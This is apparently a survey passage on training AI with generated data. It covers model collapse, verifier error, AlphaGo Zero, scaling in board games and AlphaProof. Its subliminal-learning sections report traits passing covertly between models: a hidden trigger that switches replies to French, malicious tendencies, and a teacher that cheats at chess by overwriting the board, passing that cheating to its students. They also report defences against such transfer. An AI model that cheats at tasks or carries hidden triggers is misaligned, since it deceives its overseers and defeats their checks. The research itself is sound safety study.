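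The paper's best-known claim is that as little as 1% generated data can stop larger datasets from helping. (*Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the literature, gives the figure as 0.1%.) There is no threshold, because any fixed share of generated data limits how low the error can fall, but for a small share that limit is very low. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share adds an error of only 0.0001, and the ordinary error does not fall to that level until there are 10,000 examples per parameter. With one third generated data, the limit is about 0.11, which the ordinary error reaches at around nine examples per parameter. These ratios do not transfer directly to language models, but they suggest that a trace of poor generated text does much less harm than a large share.

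Experiments only partly support the theory. Small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving, as the theory predicts. GPT-2 models trained on simple stories improved more slowly when generated stories were added, but the experimenters did not observe the eventual plateau they predicted. When trained only on generated stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

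In September 2026, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* found the same limit when the model learns through many small adjustments, as neural networks do. It attributes this to mixing real and generated examples during training. This suggests that, at least for linear regression, training on the generated examples first and then on enough real ones to correct the errors could avoid the limit.

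### What separates the two camps

Gerstgrasser's and Dohmatob's results are compatible. Gerstgrasser's shows that error need not grow from generation to generation if developers keep their data, and Dohmatob's shows that error may stop falling as the dataset grows. Both findings hold for the hundredth model in the accumulation example. Its error is only 63% higher than the first model's, but it is no lower, even with a hundred times as much data.

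Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of "collapse". *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight in 28 papers. Three concern rising error: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. The other five are shrinking variance, lost rare cases, merged or missing categories, invented content, and a change in the scaling law. In one experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

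Even in their original work, Shumailov and colleagues switch between definitions of collapse. They prove that, for bell curves, the variance vanishes and the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this distance grows because the mean drifts a little further in each generation, not because the variance vanishes. They also point out that perplexity in the Wikipedia experiment levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is not collapse under several of the definitions.

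Researchers also disagree about the quality of generated data. The strong-collapse result assumes that the gap c² stays fixed as the dataset grows, while Schaeffer and colleagues expect generated text to improve as models do, which would lower the limit. They conclude that catastrophic or endlessly growing error is unlikely when generated data accumulates alongside human data, but they expect some rare cases to be lost and think scaling laws may change. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the critique is not an independent review of it.

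In an idealised model where each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample, the number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of how varied the data is. For trillions of tokens of text, this implies trillions of generations. However, rare items disappear much sooner, and useful abilities can too. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained image generators repeatedly on their own output, starting with 32,768 real pictures. The early models created new images. Within several generations, the models could only copy pictures from their training sets, even though the overall range of the images had changed little.

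### Measuring and forecasting the damage

Recent reviews have not settled the dispute. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible. The first claim fits the theory, but the second is harder to accept because a developer who kept the original data can train a new model on it, and damaged models can also recover.

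Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, tested whether small models could recover after training repeatedly on their own stories. A short session with 0.5% real data worked poorly, especially for later generations, which ended with perplexities of up to 124. A full session with 10% real data brought models from the second, fourth, sixth and eighth generations back to perplexities between 37 and 41.

Zhang's main finding is that ordinary tests can miss the early stages of model collapse. In an experiment with GPT-2, perplexity on real text improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over the first two generations, then rose to 208 by the tenth. The entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model gives many tokens a reasonable chance, fell from the start. Across five runs with simple stories, entropy dropped below half its original value a median of two generations before perplexity visibly worsened.

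However, a drop in entropy does not reliably predict collapse. In a second GPT-2 series, which included 10% real data in every generation, entropy also fell below half its original value by the second generation, but the series did not collapse. Perplexity never rose above 34 and ended at 29.7, slightly better than at the start.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) tries to forecast the loss of rare cases without running every chain of models. Zhang, Du and Luhan trained many models for only one generation, starting from datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and counted the rare examples each model produced. They used these counts to estimate the probability of moving from one count to another in a single generation, then combined the probabilities to predict the outcome after six generations.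 For nine of the ten types of simple model, the predicted risk of failure was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed over the generations, it was off by 16.4 points.

Their work on images of clothing also shows that a category can still contain many images after its typical examples have become rarer. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The random noise that the experimenters added to the generated images had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, and had made the real bags less recognisable. A laboratory that only counted the documents on a rare subject could miss the same kind of loss.

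These forecasts are far from practical use. Each model trained on only 128 examples, so a category with a 5% share had about six examples. The method also works best when all generations behave alike, but laboratories keep changing their models' size, design and training.

### AI-written text in web data

A laboratory can train on AI-generated text without meaning to, because people publish so much of it. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's systems were generating about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of all the words people produced. At that rate, they would generate over 36 trillion words a year, more than the number of tokens in Microsoft AI's training set, although much of this text would have stayed in private conversations. It is uncertain how much of the web is now AI-written.

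Shumailov and colleagues argue that this favours whoever collected web text before language models became popular. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories already have such collections, so they can keep a clean base. But an old collection contains nothing about later events or discoveries. For these, developers have to use newer pages, which mix human and generated text.

Generated text is difficult to remove when nobody has labelled it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi et al., 2026) scores whole collections of text instead of single documents. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text written before AI writing was common.

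The score ranked collections fairly well by how much AI text they contained, even when that text came from model families left out of the calibration. False alarms were harder to control because legal documents, medical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive. A simple threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended, and a better statistical procedure brought the rate close to the target. Myakala and colleagues also trained models on the contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to it. They warn that removing too much text carries its own risk. Their tests were small and used contaminating text from a single generation of models or from handwritten templates, so the results do not show what happens after many rounds of training.

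### How close the experiments come to laboratory practice

Complete replacement is the least realistic setup and produces the most dramatic results. Accumulation is more realistic, but it is pessimistic in one respect because the experiments add no new human data after the first round. A fixed mixture of good and poor data resembles a web crawl in which nobody has identified the AI text. It is less like deliberate synthetic data, where developers choose the generator, give it human documents to work from and test whether the result helps. A single round of such text can improve a model, as it did in the pre-training experiments. Developers can also filter the text with a verifier.

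The number of generations is also small in practice. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Even if all of Llama 3's extra text had come from earlier models, that would have been only two rounds of training on model output. Automated research could increase the number of generations by producing new models much faster than people produce new text.

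For a system beyond human level, the more serious difficulty is that the remedy requires good original data to keep. In a field that AI systems had just opened up, the results of real experiments would take the place of human data, and a model trained on only a few of them would learn only the most common patterns. By the reasoning in *A Tale of Tails*, writing more text about those results would not reveal the less common patterns. The laboratory would need to run more experiments, which in AI research means more research compute.

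The formula for strong collapse would be a poor guide in that situation, for the same reason that loss on human text would be. *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing, whether it is worse or better. If the test data were human experts' answers, any improvement on those answers would count as an error under the formula.

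## How generated data passes on errors and hidden traits

Generated text can harm a model trained on it even when the developer preserves the rare cases. The text can contain wrong answers that look right, and it can pass on traits of the model that wrote it. Developers usually check for wrong answers, but those checks do little to remove the traits.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

In filtering, the developer trains the next model only on answers that pass a verifier. Suppose the verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right, the verifier keeps 190 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so about 70% of the training data is right. If the questions are harder and the model gets only 20 right, the same verifier keeps 19 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the data is right.

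The general rule is easiest to see as a ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × φ/ψ

Here φ is the share of right answers that pass and ψ is the share of wrong answers that pass. This verifier improves the ratio of right to wrong answers 9.5 times, however hard the questions are. For 70% of the passing answers to the harder questions to be right, it would have to pass only about 0.8% of wrong answers. Adding a second verifier of the same quality would raise the share from 16% to 65% if the two made unrelated mistakes, but two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

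On tasks beyond human ability, both numbers are likely to get worse. Right answers are rare because the model can barely do the task, and the verifier is weaker because nobody can supply reliable examples of good and bad work to build or test it with. If the verifier passed 30% of wrong answers and 2% of all answers were right, only about 6% of the filtered data would be right. A proof checker largely avoids this problem because it passes almost no wrong proofs, so a low success rate uses more compute but does not contaminate the data.

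### When imperfect checking is enough

A model can still learn the right rule from data that contains mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the verifier must be in an idealised case. A generator sorts examples into two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier discards some of the examples, and a simple classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the result depends on whether p is above or below a breakdown point:

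p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p*, but learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. At the breakdown point p*, the filtered data contains equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Without filtering, p* is 50%. With the verifier in the example, it is about 90%, so that verifier would be good enough when 80% of the generator's answers are wrong, but not when 98% are.

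The sharp switch depends on there being only two classes, so that each example has only one possible wrong label. On tasks with many possible answers, scattered mistakes should do less damage than a single mistake that the generator repeatedly makes and the verifier accepts.

Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on a standard problem in linear algebra, finding the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. They trained a small Transformer on 200,000 examples, and 20% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, the best candidate was that accurate in 60% of cases, but the one it rated most likely was that accurate in only 19%. The model often produced an accurate answer but rated a less accurate one as more likely.

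A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, while perfect filtering nearly doubled accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers. The formula requires rejecting 75% of wrong answers when the generator is wrong 80% of the time. The requirement was probably looser in practice because many of the mistakes were small. Two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth.

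In their other experiment, they trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarize the whole collection. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries that best matched the human ones did better than a model trained on all the human summaries. But this selection needed human summaries for comparison, and nothing equivalent would exist above human level.

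Without the human summaries, selection by the newer Llama 3 did about as well as random selection, even though Llama 3 writes better summaries. Llama 2's own selection did better, possibly because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. A stronger model is therefore not always a better verifier. A laboratory has to measure how often its verifier is wrong, which requires some answers already known to be right or wrong.

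### Repeated and heavier selection

Filtering can also teach a model the verifier's own mistakes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this in linear regression. Their verifier has a slightly wrong estimate of the true relationship and accepts data points that roughly fit that estimate. At first, filtering can improve the model by removing random errors. Over many rounds of filtering and retraining, however, the model converges to the verifier's biased estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. If a verifier encoded what human experts believe, models trained this way over many rounds would tend towards those beliefs, whether or not they were true.

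Generating more candidates can make a weak verifier less reliable. When a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, each extra candidate is another chance to find a wrong answer that the verifier rates highly. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, demonstrated this with short computer programs, scoring each by the share of test cases it got right. When they chose the best program by running every candidate, the average score rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. But when a learned verifier chose by surface features of the code, the score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048.

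The decline did not recur in a larger test, where the programs chosen by learned verifiers merely stopped improving. When language models judged code, a weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one remained more reliable. Here the problem arose from selection alone, but a model can also learn to exploit its verifier during RL.

Reddy and Karmakar ran some of the selected programs and retrained the verifier on the results. This reduced the gap between the verifier's scores and the programs' real performance from about 0.27 to nearly zero.

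### Traits in data that seems unrelated to them

A verifier that checks only for errors will not remove other traits passed on through generated data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that appears unrelated to that trait. In a typical experiment, the teacher is a language model instructed to love owls. The experimenters have it continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train another copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these lists and ask it for its favourite animal. It names owls more often than a control model trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

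Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that the size of the effect varies greatly. In their most striking result, a control version of Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while a version trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But some animals became less popular after training that should have made them more popular, and the Ministral model hardly changed.

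The signal is hard to detect in the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary numbers from those generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas, and it did barely better than chance.

Some mathematics helps to explain why unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the starting model's by a small amount Δ, and J is the matrix that describes how the starting model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. How far this takes it in the teacher's direction is proportional to

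Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

This is never negative, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, because a student with different parameters would have a different J. It also covers only one small step, so it does not predict how much of a trait will transfer in real training.

### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

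Most early experiments used simple preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that more complex traits can transfer too. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher.

Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, students replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could not win fairly, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, while the original model did so in 11%.

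In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. The French trigger also transferred through ordinary text, but the effect was weaker and the training used 50 times as much data. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

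### How far the effect depends on the set-up

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, and letter counting did not transfer from Qwen to a model from another family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and designs. When the student learned from number lists, this transfer was usually much weaker. Between copies of the same small model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training text both differed, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

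A shared starting model mattered less in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A preference for an animal passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer was not well hidden, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left these names out.

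Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In their experiments, transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 13% without it, close to the original 9%.

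Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters, so transfer does not strictly require LoRA, but their model had only 160 million parameters. The strength of the effect when laboratories train their largest models is still unknown.

### Chains of models

A trait can weaken without disappearing when each model trains on the previous one's output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Only the original teacher trained on text about owls. Each later model was a fresh copy of the same starting model, trained on lists of numbers generated by the one before. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about animals, the first student in 56% of its answers and the tenth in 21%. The starting model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

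Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls either, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teacher's. When Vo and colleagues added the students' shift to the internal activity of the untrained model, that model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A laboratory that tested only behaviour in one setting could wrongly conclude that a trait had gone.

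The rate of decline may not be typical. The experimenters ran three chains and chose two of the teachers because they produced many usable number lists. Each generation also started from a fresh copy of the same model, which makes transfer easier than between models with separate pre-training. On the other hand, nothing in the later training rewarded a love of owls, whereas if cheating helped a model pass tests, each round of training could strengthen it again.

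### Safeguards

Checking that answers are correct is not enough to keep hidden traits out of generated data. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had teacher models with favourite animals solve school mathematics problems, then removed every solution that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the animal. Training on the remaining solutions still made Google's Gemma model 13 percentage points more likely to name the animal, averaged over training.

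Their remedy penalises the student for moving away from the starting model's predictions. The penalty is strongest early in training, then fades. Across five models, it cut the average rise in the preference from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the average gain in mathematics scores fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2, though Llama 3 lost 7 points of its gain. Rewording the problems and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently. The penalty may not suit a system meant to go far beyond its starting model, since it discourages useful changes as well as unwanted ones.

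A narrower method limits movement only in the direction associated with a particular trait, so a developer has to know which trait to look for. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) used it in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* to reduce malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, removed that requirement. They had one teacher produce data for ten tasks and trained a separate copy of the student on each. A trait should change every copy in much the same way, while the changes due to useful skills vary from task to task. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across tasks. A trait that caused an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.01 would score 100, while a skill that caused an average change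 of 10 with a variance of 25 would score 0.4.

Removing the highest-scoring direction eliminated animal preferences without harming performance on the tasks. Strengthening it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could show a developer what the trait was. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. They have not yet tested the method on traits that appear only in response to a trigger, like the switch to French, and such a trait might not change every copy in the same way.

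## What systems that surpassed people were trained on

Generated data can carry errors and hidden traits, but training on it has also produced systems that play some games better than any human. The clearest cases are board games, where a program can generate as many games as its compute allows and the rules determine who won. Mathematics is similar when a computer can check the proofs.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

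AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it had learned from 30 million positions in human experts' games and from playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and after three days it beat that version 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was also stronger than Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

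AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any board position, the network outputs a probability p for every legal move and a value v, which estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead 1,600 times, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. Each look-ahead starts from the current position and keeps following the move m with the highest value of

Q(m) + c × p(m) × √N_total / (1 + N(m))

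until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. Q(m) is the average value of the positions that earlier look-aheads reached through move m, N(m) is the number of those look-aheads, N_total is the number for all moves together, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network considers likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

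The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 70% and a quieter move 10%. When the search looks a few moves past the capture, the network rates the resulting positions poorly because a large group of stones is lost. The capture's average value falls, so the search uses more of its look-aheads on the quieter move. If the quieter move ends up with 80% of the look-aheads, the network is trained to give it a probability of 80%.

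Leaving aside a small penalty on large parameters, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(m) × log p(m)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and π(m) is the share of look-aheads that went to move m. The first term moves the value estimate towards the real result, and the second moves the network's guess towards the search's choice. The network learns to recognise without searching what previously took 1,600 look-aheads to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

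This is a kind of distillation in which the teacher is the same network with more compute, so the method does not require a stronger model. It works because late positions are easier to judge than early ones and the rules determine the exact result of a finished game. Without those results, the network might only have learned to reproduce its own mistakes.

### Human games against self-play

The 100–0 result does not show how much better self-play was than human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes how DeepMind controlled for this by training a network of similar design on expert games from an online Go server and using the same search with both networks.

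The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours. The human-trained network levelled off at about 3,500 Elo, while the self-play network passed 4,000. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, so a 500-point lead means winning about 95%. After about 15 hours, the self-play network was also better at predicting who had won professionals' games, but it was worse at predicting the professionals' next moves throughout training.

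A test of how well each network predicted human moves would therefore have ranked the weaker player first, probably because the self-play network chose better moves than the experts had. Loss on human text has the same weakness when used to measure superhuman ability.

The networks in this comparison trained on different amounts of data. The human games were a fixed collection, while self-play kept producing new ones. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. At roughly 200 moves per game, each million contains about 200 million positions, nearly seven times as many as AlphaGo's human data. The human-trained network may have levelled off partly because it had too few games, not only because the experts made mistakes.

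AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. It also found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. But its design also used human knowledge. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports the psychologist Gary Marcus's objection that the program is a hybrid of learned behaviour and built-in human knowledge. DeepMind supplied the rules and a search method suited to two-player games, and used the symmetry of the board to turn each position into eight training examples.

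### What the generated games cost

Self-play replaced human data with a great deal of compute. Training on a position once takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it. With up to 1,600 evaluations per move, producing a position could take around 500 times as much computation as training on it once, although training can reuse positions.

Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same principles, also had this imbalance. One central server could handle the training but could not generate enough games, so volunteers generated millions of them on their own computers and sent the results back.

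DeepMind's chess program, AlphaZero, trained for only nine hours. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), it then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. Training was short because DeepMind used many chips, so the time is a poor measure of the cost. Outsiders could not easily repeat the work, so the Leela project needed volunteers.

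The trained programs also rely on compute when they play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) lists the largest AlphaGo Zero network at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, and puts top professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800. Ratings from different groups of players are not strictly comparable, but these suggest that the network alone is weaker than the best humans and that search makes it superhuman.

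### How playing strength grows with compute

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much compute self-play needs as a game becomes harder. The game was Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had the snapshots play one another.

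Once a model had enough compute to improve on random play, its strength rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it played perfectly. A model with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of their games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. More compute may simply give a model more strategies to choose from, but Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

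Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 took roughly 118,000 (7^6) times as much. All these models had a perfect verifier and could generate unlimited data, but they still needed that compute. The result may not carry over to research, where nobody knows what corresponds to board size.

Training compute could also replace search. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, until there was no search left to remove. Training happens once but search runs on every move, so extra training is worth more for a program that will play many games. Extra search makes more sense for a hard problem that only needs solving once.

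*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up marbles on a board with rotating sections. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolates from the same two games and suggests that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. However, the trend may not hold for Go or chess, and a larger network makes each look-ahead require more computation.

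In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the work to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They treated two programs' scores on the same level as a match. Ten times the training compute raised the rating by 241 Elo in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough to win nearly 80% of these matches, compared with about 95% in Hex. The formulas they fitted to smaller runs predicted performance well at up to 100 times the compute. But in Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they doubt that every RL environment has a reliable scaling law.

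### When imitation beats every expert

A model can surpass the people it learned from even without self-play, though only to a limited extent. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers with 50 million parameters on records of human games from the free chess website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in each record, and did not receive the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively.

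The researchers set the temperature close to zero, so the models nearly always chose the move they assigned the highest probability. At that setting, the chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than those players.

The gain comes from what amounts to a majority vote. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% divide equally among six different mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, while a model that always chooses the most common move plays it every time. Simply copying the frequencies cannot beat the best player. If the data mixes k players equally, the expected reward R of the mixture f̄ is the average of the players' rewards:

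R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k))/k ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature raised the 1,000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, probably ones where a player of that level might blunder.

A vote removes mistakes that players do not share, but it does not help when most of them make the same mistake or when nobody knows the best move. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why the 1,500 model gained nothing. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who blunders at random, but a 1,500 player lacks knowledge that a 2,000 player has. The 1,500 model's data also contained less varied moves, which left less for a vote to correct.

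Zhang and colleagues stress that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot. In AI research, imitation might produce a system that combines many experts' knowledge and makes fewer slips than any of them. Such a system could be better than the best human researcher, but further progress would require knowledge that none of the experts had.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

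Mathematics has no opponent to beat, but a proof checker can establish that a proof is correct as certainly as the rules of Go determine who won. Google DeepMind used a checker called Lean to train AlphaProof, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Lean accepts only statements and proofs in its own formal language, and people had written too few of these to train a strong system. DeepMind therefore had its Gemini language model translate about one million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this gave AlphaProof about 80 million formal statements to practise on.

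AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statements by searching through possible steps. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the model more likely to produce similar steps, which helped it solve harder problems. AlphaProof still relied on human data, because it started from a pre-trained language model and people had written the original problems, but it did not need human solutions to those problems.

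A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still learn from proving or disproving the resulting statement. The error matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit that found systematic differences between the original problems in one test set and their Lean versions. A proof checker cannot detect such errors, since it only checks that the proof proves the formal statement.

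For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. The two systems together earned a silver-medal score, so AlphaProof had not yet passed the best students. It sometimes needed days for a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on the ones it could prove, using compute to produce new data for a single question.

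Gains have been much smaller without a proof checker. In *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025), language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters invented their own mathematics problems, starting from "What is 1+1?". The model answered each problem several times, and training treated the most common answer as correct. Average scores on seven mathematics tests rose by 3.6 points for ordinary chat models and 3.1 points for models already trained to reason at length. The same models gained less from RL on about 7,500 human-written problems. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that the model usually makes, but these runs were too small to show where the method would stop helping.

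### Open problems and compute at the time of use

By 2026, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The proof shows that under the standard equations of fluid motion, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make its speed grow without limit within a finite time.

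OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents could run code, read stored web pages and message each other. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem, and another model then took 17 hours to produce a version of the proof that Lean could check. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, though OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs are unknown.

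People directed part of the search. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents had already settled the Euler problem, a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It later gathered the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others.

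This was a very large amount of compute for one question, but small compared with training. Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. If the model had been pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, writing 130 billion would have taken about 1/700 as much compute as pre-training. That estimate leaves out the compute the agents used to read messages and web pages, which could have been considerable.

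Better training probably contributed too. OpenAI had seen a large jump in its new model's performance and switched to a further-trained version during the project. It does not report whether 10,000 copies of an older model would have failed. It also does not report training on the proof or the agents' attempts, so the result shows what a trained model can discover with a lot of compute, but not how much it would improve by learning from its discoveries.

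It is also unclear how much the result owed to unpublished human work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this question has overshadowed the proof. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of his work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, while OpenAI said it had solved the Euler problem in a completely different way. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

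### Where self-play needs human examples

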